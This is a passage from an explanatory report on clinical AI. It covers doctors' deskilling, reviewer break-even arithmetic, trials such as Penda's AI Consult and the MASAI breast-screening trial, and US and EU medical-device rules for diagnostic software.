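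Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out a more worrying difference in the Japanese data: doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it, though the groups were the same size. They suggest that the detector may distract doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, too large for a detector to make much difference, so the patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That explanation seems likelier, but the exchange shows why a steady ADR does not prove that doctors are still finding the growths that matter most.

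### When skill loss outweighs the benefit

Even if AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, patients may be better off overall. That depends on how much AI improves performance when doctors use it, how much unaided performance falls, and how often doctors work without it.

Suppose the aid raises doctors' adenoma detection rate 14.4 percentage points above its original level, and their unaided rate falls 6 points below that level. If they work unaided in a share *u* of examinations, the average change is 14.4 × (1 − *u*) − 6 × *u*, which is zero when *u* = 14.4 ÷ (14.4 + 6), or about 71%. The hospital's overall detection rate would be higher than before unless its doctors worked unaided in more than that share of examinations.

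| Gain when the aid is on | Loss when it is off | Break-even share of unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4 points | 6 points | 71% |
| 8 points | 6 points | 57% |
| 3 points | 6 points | 33% |
| None | 6 points | 0% |

The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. After introducing the detector, the Polish centres performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it. At that rate, a gain of 14.4 points would leave patients much better off than before, but a gain of 3 points would leave them slightly worse off. If a hospital lost the system only during outages, perhaps 2% of the time, its patients would be better off with either gain.

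The table can't show where the gain and loss balance for any particular hospital, because its inputs come from studies with different doctors, patients and detectors. The 6-point loss is the disputed Polish figure. The 8-point gain is the average from 44 trials, according to Zhou, whose own hospital at Stanford tried a detector for three months and found no significant gain. The Polish study can't supply both figures, because the gain has to be measured from its doctors' original 28.4%. They found about 3 points more with the detector on than off, but their rate with it on was no higher than the original.

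Budzyń and colleagues also note that if AI had already weakened the skills of the doctors in the trials, their unaided results would be too low and the benefit of AI would look too large. In the extreme case, 6 of the 8 points would be lost skill and only 2 would be a real gain, lowering the break-even share to 25%. Zhou points out that nobody can tell how far this applies without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

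The calculation also leaves out the harm from lost skill while the system is running. Doctors need their own skill to catch what the system misses, which the British mammogram readers often failed to do. Even a hospital whose system never goes down therefore has a reason to keep its doctors skilled.

### Deciding which skills must survive

A hospital can't practise everything, so it should start by deciding which skills its doctors must keep. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, raised this question at a conference reported by Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. A useful test is whether patients would come to harm without the skill during an outage, or when the system is running but wrong. Here is how a hospital might apply it:

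| Skill | If the system is down | If the system is wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of a torn aorta in a patient with chest pain | The patient may die before it comes back | Only the doctor at the bedside may notice | Every emergency doctor keeps it |
| Spotting adenomas | Most examinations can wait a few days | The endoscopist has to see what the detector missed | Every endoscopist keeps it |
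| Matching unusual features to rare genetic diseases | The patient can usually wait | A specialist can check with a genetic test | A few specialists keep it |
| Adding up a risk score by hand | A printed chart will do | A second calculator will show the error | It can lapse |

Some doctors think clinicians will need to keep fewer skills over time, and surgery offers a precedent. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, told the same conference that he used to worry about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would cope with complications, because they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

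Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts. An endoscopist with a detector might put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing hidden stretches of bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the system is absent or misleading.

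The comparison with surgery supports letting some skills lapse, but not too early. Keyhole surgery became safe without the old skill because new techniques came to handle many, though not all, of the complications, and Chehade says that people have to work towards such solutions. A surgeon can usually see that an operation is going wrong, whereas a clinician gets no such warning of a missed adenoma or an incomplete differential. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, adds that cyber-attacks and IT failures can make any system unavailable. A hospital should therefore let a diagnostic skill lapse only once it has another way to catch the system's errors and a plan for outages.

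### Measuring unaided performance

Once a hospital has its list, it needs to know how well its doctors perform without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, because a combined figure could rise while unaided performance fell. As in medical schools, the first measurement should come before the system is launched.

Routine results can show whether a department's unaided performance has fallen, but one doctor does too few colonoscopies for the same check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the detector was introduced and as many from after. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each before and 34 after. At that rate, it would take years to detect a fall of that size in any one of them.

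The hospital can check each clinician's unaided skill using recorded cases with known answers. If a doctor gets 80% of 100 cases right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100)), so the test can detect a large loss of skill but not a small one. The set should include cases that the hospital's own system got wrong. Recorded cases can't show whether an endoscopist rushes the examination, so an endoscopy unit should also record withdrawal times.

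Greengrass warns against judging doctors by how much they use AI. Doctors tend to get more help with harder cases, so a heavy user may seem to be losing skill when their patients are just harder to diagnose. It is fairer to compare each doctor with their own earlier unaided results on cases of similar type and difficulty.

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), the European endoscopy society's position statement, recommends monitoring performance continuously for as long as a system is in use. It also calls for doctors to be competent in standard endoscopy. Uri Kopylov and Asaf Levartovsky had earlier cautioned, in another of the letters about the Polish study, that the guidelines being developed for training rest on little evidence.

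### Scheduling sessions without AI

The idea of AI-free practice draws heavily on aviation. After flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert warning that continuous use of automatic flight systems could make pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong. Its later guidance for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flying in everyday procedures and training.

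Another FAA document cites a NASA study that concluded that cognitive skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, erode quickly without practice. Diagnosis depends on skills of this kind. But pilots can choose a quiet moment to fly by hand and then switch the autopilot back on, whereas a patient examined on a day when clinicians work without AI may lose a real benefit.

Van de Sande and colleagues suggest periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. If the aid raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, examining one patient in 20 without it would miss adenomas in about four of every 1,000 patients that the aid would have revealed. Simulation avoids these misses. Doctors can also avoid them by committing to an answer before turning the AI on, which works for scans and most differential diagnoses. This is harder in colonoscopy, where a second look means passing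 the camera through the bowel again.

Switching the system off may not be enough, however. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. If the fall was real, frequent AI-free days did not prevent it. Mori told Lenharo that deskilling has no established solution yet.

Sessions should therefore give doctors prompt feedback on what they missed and a reason to search carefully, both of which ordinary AI-free days may lack. In an emergency department, each doctor might spend one session a month on ten recent cases with the system hidden. They would write a differential and a plan for each case, compare their answers with the final diagnosis, and review any missed cannot-miss condition with a colleague. Once or twice a year, the whole department could rehearse an outage during a planned shift with extra senior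 staff. This would also show whether the printed charts are where people expect them.

Nobody knows how often such sessions are needed. Even in aviation, the FAA (2022) appears to advise against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A hospital can start with monthly sessions and adjust the frequency based on its doctors' unaided scores. If the scores fall, it should look at what happens in the sessions before adding more.

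## Placing the human expert where errors can be caught

Practice can keep doctors able to recognise a wrong diagnosis, but they also have to be in a position to notice it. Hospitals and software makers often promise that a "human in the loop" will catch the system's mistakes, but this depends on what that person sees, how much time they have and what they can still change. Even a skilled reviewer can make the results worse if they are put in the wrong position.

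### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information independent of what the system was given. Suppose a system is given the triage note of the woman with chest pain and outputs "reflux", but the nurse didn't record her weak pulse. A senior doctor who checks the output against the same note will probably agree with it, while one who examines her may notice the pulse and disagree.

The reviewer also has to be able to make the diagnosis alone. The beginners in the trial by Teng and colleagues, for example, could not have served as reviewers.

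Wu and colleagues warn that heavy workloads and time pressure undermine the checking of AI output. A doctor with a minute per case will tend to agree with the AI, since disagreeing means finding a reason and writing it down.

Authority to overrule a decision matters only while the decision can still be changed. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, learned this while building AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early plan to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient, and taking them back was awkward. Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician finishes typing in a field.

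Finally, reviewers need to learn what happened to the patients whose cases they reviewed. Without that feedback, they can't tell whether they overrule the system too often or too seldom.

### Four positions for the expert

| Position | What the expert sees | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Expert decides, with advice | The patient and the system's advice | Errors that the expert shares or that the advice makes persuasive |
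| Expert reviews every output | Every result, often without the patient | Errors that look plausible in the record |
| Expert sees only flagged cases | Cases that the system marks as risky or uncertain | Confident errors in all the other cases |
| No expert | Nothing, except perhaps a later audit | All of them |

A diagnostic system is a decision aid when an expert uses its advice to make the decision, and a stand-in for the expert when no expert is involved. If an expert reviews every output, the system can be either, depending on whether the expert forms an independent view. If experts see only flagged cases, the system stands in for them with every patient it doesn't flag.

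### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Suppose a system gets 5 in every 100 diagnoses wrong. A reviewer checks all 100, catches 65% of the errors, and overrules 4% of the correct diagnoses.

- Errors the reviewer misses: 5 × 0.35 = 1.75
- Correct answers the reviewer spoils: 95 × 0.04 = 3.8
- Final errors: 1.75 + 3.8 = 5.55

Without the reviewer, there would have been 5 errors. The reviewer corrects most of the system's errors but also wrongly changes 4% of its correct answers, which outnumber the errors 19 to 1.

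The reviewer breaks even when the errors they catch equal the ones they create. They catch 5 × 0.65 = 3.25, so they can afford to overrule 3.25 ÷ 95, or about 3.4%, of the correct answers. That limit shrinks as the system improves:

| System's errors per 100 cases | Errors caught at 65% | Break-even rate of wrongly overruling correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 16.3% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.2% |
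| 5 | 3.25 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.7% |

These numbers are invented, but real doctors can do worse. The skin doctors who used CORA ended up with the right answer on 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (34%), and with a wrong answer on 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). To break even, they could have got only 31 of those 644 wrong, or about 5%. The same arithmetic applies even though they were answering exam-style questions and had the final say.

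The calculation counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. If the reviewer catches 3.25 errors and creates 3.8, they still do more good than harm as long as the errors they catch are, on average, at least 1.2 times as harmful as the ones they create. For example, a reviewer who catches a torn aorta is worth having even if they also send a few people with reflux for an unnecessary scan. A hospital should therefore weigh errors by the harm they do as well as count them.

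Reviewing fewer cases can help too. Suppose the system flags 20 of the 100 cases, and those 20 contain 4 of its 5 errors. With the same skill, the reviewer catches 2.6 errors and spoils 0.64 correct answers, leaving 3.04 errors across the 100 cases. If the flags were no better than chance, the 20 cases would contain only one error, and 5.11 errors would remain. The value of reviewing only flagged cases therefore depends on how well the flags find the errors.

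### Doctors who decide with advice

The argument over whether doctors add anything began with the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described earlier, in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used it. The same group later tested patient management instead of diagnosis. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 did better in that trial than those without it but took longer, and again did not clearly beat the model alone.

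GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the gap has been narrower in some newer trials. It was two to five points in the study by Everett and colleagues.

The best recent evidence comes from the randomised part of the NOHARM study. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalist physicians each write plans for six cases, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were better when they could use AI, but still scored below those that leading models produced alone.

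Many physicians made little use of GPT-5.4. Those who consulted it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, including the bad suggestions, they would have outscored both their own plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The doctors and the model were therefore missing different things, which is the main reason to use both. But GPT-5.4 may be able to give better advice than it did in those short chats, so this doesn't show that the combination would beat the strongest system working alone.

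The scoring may also favour the AI. The automatic grader counted anything a plan did not state as an omission, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without writing down. But the doctors and models had nearly the same instructions, so this only partly excuses the doctors' omissions.

A Chinese study found the same pattern in treatment planning. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians planned treatment for difficult cases. They averaged 53 points out of 100 unaided, 61 with a search tool and 66 with an AI system, but the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than the assisted physicians' plans for the same cases. Several of the researchers work for the company behind the system.

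All of these studies used written cases, in which someone had already questioned the patient and decided what to record. They are good evidence that doctors waste useful advice, but much weaker evidence that patients would be safe without a doctor, because the doctors had no chance to gather information independently.

### A system that checks the clinician

At Penda, clinicians make the decisions and AI Consult, which runs in the background on GPT-4o, reviews them. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised internship, and often have no senior colleague to ask. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read, and a red alert stays on screen until the clinician acknowledges it. An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits.

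A clinician who has examined the patient and typed in a plan has formed a view before any alert appears. The design also limits interruptions. Clinicians got too many red alerts when every gap in a patient's history triggered one, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept the alert for missing vital signs.

Korom and colleagues, who include staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

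A larger team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, which can happen when a trial randomises clinicians instead of patients. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Neither result shows a clear effect. The likely range for the effect of AI is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

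The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found better notes, and in the trial experts were also more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate. But AI Consult prompts clinicians to write things down, so notes can improve more than care does. Failure was rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement and made a small benefit hard to detect.

The trial also shows how clinicians used their authority to overrule the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these choices unjustified. This reverses the reviewer's problem, because the tool flagged a problem and the clinician with the final say often set the warning aside. Agweyu and colleagues think this uneven use may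 have weakened the tool's effect on patients.

An alert that reaches the clinician can matter a great deal. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. One case can't show how often the tool helps, but the trial was too small to measure its effect on outcomes that rare. The researchers estimate that doing so would take more than 100,000 patients.

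### Sending the riskiest scans to a second reader

The strongest evidence for using AI to decide how much human attention each case gets comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

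According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had only one reader. For 1,000 women, that means about 1,100 readings (900 + 2 × 100) instead of 2,000, close to the 44% cut in workload that the trial reported.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

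| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers (found between screening rounds), per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which includes 1. The whole interval is below 1.20, the trial's limit for counting screening with AI as no worse.

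Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed in the next two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have been growing too slowly ever to do harm. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

MASAI supports removing only the second reader from low-risk scans, because a radiologist still read every scan. Data from Norway show why removing both readers would be riskier. The version of the software that MASAI used gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Some of the rest may not have been visible on the earlier scan, but any that were visible had received lower risk scores. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%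 of screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers.

As in MASAI, radiologists in Germany's routine screening detected more cancers with AI. In a study of 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called women back at about the same rate.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. The approach keeps the human and AI readings independent, but it adds a reader, whereas MASAI saves one, so it suits services with enough radiologists.

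### Systems that act without a doctor

The clearest example of a stand-in is the eye-screening system mentioned in the first section, which met the US regulator's targets. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes use it and 100 have the eye damage it looks for. At a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, it flags about 171 people, 87 of them correctly. An eye specialist who examines everyone it flags will catch the 84 false alarms, but nobody will catch the 13 people it wrongly clears, who make up about 1.5% of those told they are fine.

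That may be a good bargain for a slow disease where the alternative is no screening at all.

In 2026, Utah began testing how much of a different task, renewing prescriptions, AI can do without a doctor. The AI service, run by the company Doctronic, covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions and costs the patient $4. It can't start a new prescription, handle addictive drugs or change a treatment plan, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

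The plan for Doctronic's AI is to withdraw human review in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system calls a clinician only when its rules require it. Between January and September, it received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

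Early results look good, but they come from a weak form of review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. Doctronic's other figure, 97%, counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor saw only the renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not know about a new symptom if the AI had failed to ask about it. The state has started an independent review.

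In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

Physicians objected to how the pilot began as well as to the risks. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from news reports, and that 11 members asked the state to stop it. The five people overseeing it were AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state has since set up a working group with the board. Supporters consider the safeguards meaningful and point to the shortage of clinicians (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). By October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

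The Doctronic pilot involves renewing prescriptions rather than diagnosing, so it provides little evidence about whether a system could safely tell the woman with chest pain what is wrong. But it does remove an opportunity for diagnosis, because a doctor who renews someone's blood pressure tablets might notice that the patient has become short of breath.

### The case for removing the reviewer

As diagnostic systems improve, a reviewer has to leave almost all of their correct answers alone to improve overall accuracy, and studies of doctors using AI suggest that most don't. If a system made errors in 1 case in 100, a reviewer who corrected two thirds of them would still lower overall accuracy by wrongly changing 1% of its correct answers.

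Diagnostic AI also produces too much output for doctors to review. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to shift doctors from checking every output to auditing the system, because continuous case-by-case checking is "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable". A reviewer who approves hundreds of results a day may add little to the process, but their signature can lead others to believe that someone has checked the results.

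Many patients who might use an unsupervised AI system have no doctor to see instead. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in richer countries. In the NOHARM cases, doing nothing risked severe harm more often than following any of the AI systems tested. Requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis protects patients who can reach a doctor, but it may deny help to those who can't.

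Other models could do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's advice, and teams of models from different companies outperformed a model reviewing its own work by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer. A second model isn't subject to fatigue, but it reads the same record as the first, so it can't supply the missing pulse either.

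### The case for keeping one

Those who favor keeping the reviewer can accept the arithmetic but dispute its inputs. The system's error rate is usually measured on cases with complete information. In an emergency department, where a note may be wrong or unfinished, the system will make more errors, and a doctor who sees the patient will catch more of them. Both changes raise the break-even rate.

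A faulty system can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a tired doctor's mistake affects one patient. A doctor reviewing the system's results may be the first to notice something odd, but may miss the pattern because they see one patient at a time. Sánchez describes a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed poorly when researchers tested it independently. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and nobody had noticed the problem in routine use. A hospital that keeps its reviewers therefore still needs to audit the system's results regularly.

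The evidence that doctors waste good advice may show that they need a better position in the process, but it doesn't show that they should be removed. In the NOHARM study, doctors had to ask for help, and they didn't ask for much. At Penda, help appeared automatically at every visit, though clinicians still ignored a lot of it. A hospital can train clinicians to overrule the system less often, or let them overrule it only when they can name a finding it lacked. Nobody has tested that rule, but it would target the errors that a person is best placed to catch.

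Current evidence makes a good case for removing the human reviewer from narrow, repeated tasks where later results reveal mistakes, but a weak one for doing so in open-ended diagnosis of someone who could die that day. Most of the results in which AI alone beats doctors are about open-ended diagnosis, but they come from written cases. The results from real patients are about screening, and MASAI kept a radiologist on every scan.

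### Who will review if students stop learning to diagnose

Wherever the human expert sits in the process, they need to be able to diagnose without the system. Today's reviewers learned to do this before such systems were common, but their successors may never learn to if the fears about never-skilling prove right.

If a new generation of reviewers caught 40% of the system's errors instead of 65% and still wrongly overruled 4% of its correct answers, the final total would rise from 5.55 errors to 6.8 (3 + 3.8). The break-even rate for wrongly overruling correct answers would fall from 3.4% to 2.1%. Those figures would give a hospital good reason to remove its reviewers. Its students would then have even less reason to learn the skill and fewer people to learn it from. Each step would be reasonable, but eventually nobody would be able to check the system.

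Flagging can speed up the loss of skill. If radiologists read 44% fewer scans, trainees may get less practice, and if they see mainly the flagged ones, they may lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like. Agweyu and colleagues raise the same worry about clinicians who rely on automated reasoning for years, though their trial was too short to test it. In Penda's earlier study, however, the share of visits in which the first AI response was red fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians used the tool. They may have been learning from it, or they might only have learned what to type to avoid a red response.

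Even if future systems are good enough not to need human reviewers, someone will have to establish that they are. The NOHARM test relied on 29 physicians, who supplied 12,747 ratings of possible actions, and the Penda trial used a panel of experts to judge the alerts. Later events can replace some of this judgement, as interval cancers do in screening. But many diagnoses are never settled so clearly, and even a biopsy usually needs a pathologist to read it.

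A health system could keep a smaller group of specialists in practice for each task, with protected time to work on cases without AI, instead of requiring every doctor to remain a reviewer for every disease. It should decide how many specialists it needs before it cuts their work, because each one takes many years to train.

### Choosing a position and checking that it works

For the chest pain patient, the emergency department should let the doctor decide and have the system check the doctor's list of diagnoses in the background, as Penda does. The doctor has information that the system lacks, and the system can interrupt when the list omits a cannot-miss diagnosis. A breast-screening service with too few radiologists has good reason to copy MASAI. A remote clinic with no eye specialist could let a system screen people with diabetes, as long as someone can treat those it flags.

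Whichever position it chooses, the hospital should measure how many of the system's errors reviewers catch and how many of its correct answers they wrongly change. Both counts require a final diagnosis from a source other than the reviewer, such as a scan, a biopsy or a follow-up call. If reviewers introduce more errors than they catch, even after weighting the errors by harm, the hospital should first check which of the five conditions is missing. A reviewer who has one minute and only the system's summary may do much better with five minutes and the full record.

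When experts see only flagged cases, they should also review a random sample of the rest to check how well the flags are working. In the earlier example, the system would leave 8,000 of 10,000 cases unflagged, with 100 errors among them. A 10% sample would contain about 10 of those errors, and a reviewer who catches 65% would find six or seven. That is enough for the hospital to notice if the number of errors doubles or triples, but more than 90 of the 100 errors would still reach patients. If the system misses a dangerous disease in even a few of the sampled cases, the hospital should go back to having a person review every case until it knows why.

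## Rules that follow from the declared purpose

Medical device law depends mainly on a product's intended purpose, which is the use its maker declares for it, so the maker has usually settled which rules apply before a hospital sees the product. In the United States, software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the European Union's definition is similar. The type of software makes no difference, so the same test applies to a language model and a rule-based program from the 1970s.

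Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which the EU's member states endorsed, the risk of harm affects how strict the rules for a device are, but not whether software counts as a device.

The same model can be unregulated as a training tool and regulated as a decision aid. *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists quiz apps, flash cards and cardiac arrest simulations for health professionals, because they don't help anyone assess a specific patient. The same reasoning covers a model that quizzes students about an invented patient with chest pain. If the model comments on a real patient's triage note, its maker needs either an exemption or a regulator's approval.

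The distinction protects today's patients and largely ignores later ones. Device law would never reach a tutor whose errors its students carried into practice.

### The American exemption for decision support

In December 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from device law through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet all four conditions below. The examples come from, or closely follow, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the statute.

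| The software must | Meets the condition | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor | Uses a doctor's written report of an electrocardiogram | Analyses the tracing itself |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Uses symptoms, a blood pressure reading and clinical guidelines | Uses a glucose sensor's readings every 30 minutes |
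| Support or give recommendations to a health care professional | Gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses | Gives the list to the patient |
| Enable that professional to review the basis of the recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it | Shows which guideline a non-urgent suggestion follows and which data are missing | Raises an alarm for sepsis |

The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers take it into account in their planning. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions the statute doesn't contain. The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026, then issued a slightly corrected version of the new guidance on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*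 (2026) calls the changes incremental, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the agency didn't ask for public comment first.

Under the FDA's revised guidance, software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive is still a device, because the agency considers such output more than a recommendation. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software that gives a doctor a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show just one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

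A maker that relies on this leniency is less protected than one whose product is truly exempt, because its product is still a device and the FDA can revise its guidance. After giving notice and taking comments, the government can also withdraw the exemption from a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The system for the woman with chest pain is similar to the differential diagnosis example, but the result differs because her case is urgent. The FDA doesn't accept that a clinician can properly review the basis of a recommendation for a critical, time-sensitive decision. It therefore treats software as a device if it uses electrocardiogram reports and heart enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can qualify for the leniency, but not if it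 predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The same model could therefore count as a medical device in a hospital's emergency department but not in an outpatient clinic, where it lists possible causes of months of fatigue.

The exemption also covers only advice to health care professionals, whom the FDA defines as people licensed, registered or certified to provide care. Most medical students are not, so a decision aid sold to students for use on real patients would probably fall outside the exemption.

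### Whether being able to check the advice is enough

The FDA interprets the review condition in light of automation bias. It recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed it, and how well it worked in which patients. The screen should also show the doctor what patient information is missing, such as the woman's pulse if nobody entered it.

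These requirements are sensible, and a careful doctor would use the information, but there is little evidence that being able to check advice is enough to prevent automation bias. The dermatologists who used CORA could read the passages behind its answers, which are the kind of basis the statute refers to, yet passages that seemed supportive often led them to accept wrong answers.

Reviewing the basis of a recommendation also does little to reveal omissions, which were the main source of severe errors in the NOHARM study. A doctor can read every source behind a list of three diagnoses and still not notice that a fourth is missing.

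The case for excluding urgent decisions is stronger, because a doctor can't review advice there is no time to read. The evidence the FDA cites, a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference, is weaker support, and medical studies disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the intended use. A clinic doctor with one minute per patient may have no more time to check the advice than an emergency doctor, yet the maker can truthfully describe the clinic's decisions as non-urgent.

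The evidence for the FDA's preference for lists over single answers is also uncertain, because lists seemed to make the radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues more likely to follow wrong advice.

The review condition excludes software that nobody could check from the exemption, but meeting it does not show that clinicians will reject wrong advice. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore test whether its clinicians resist wrong advice, because no regulator will have required such a test.

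### Device classes in the European Union

The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that interprets a patient's information to support a diagnosis usually counts as a medical device there, while software that searches a library for matching records usually doesn't.

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation then sorts diagnostic software by what could happen if a decision based on it went wrong:

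| Possible result of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Any other decision about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

The maker of a product in Class IIa or above needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. Makers of most Class I products can declare for themselves that their products meet the rules.

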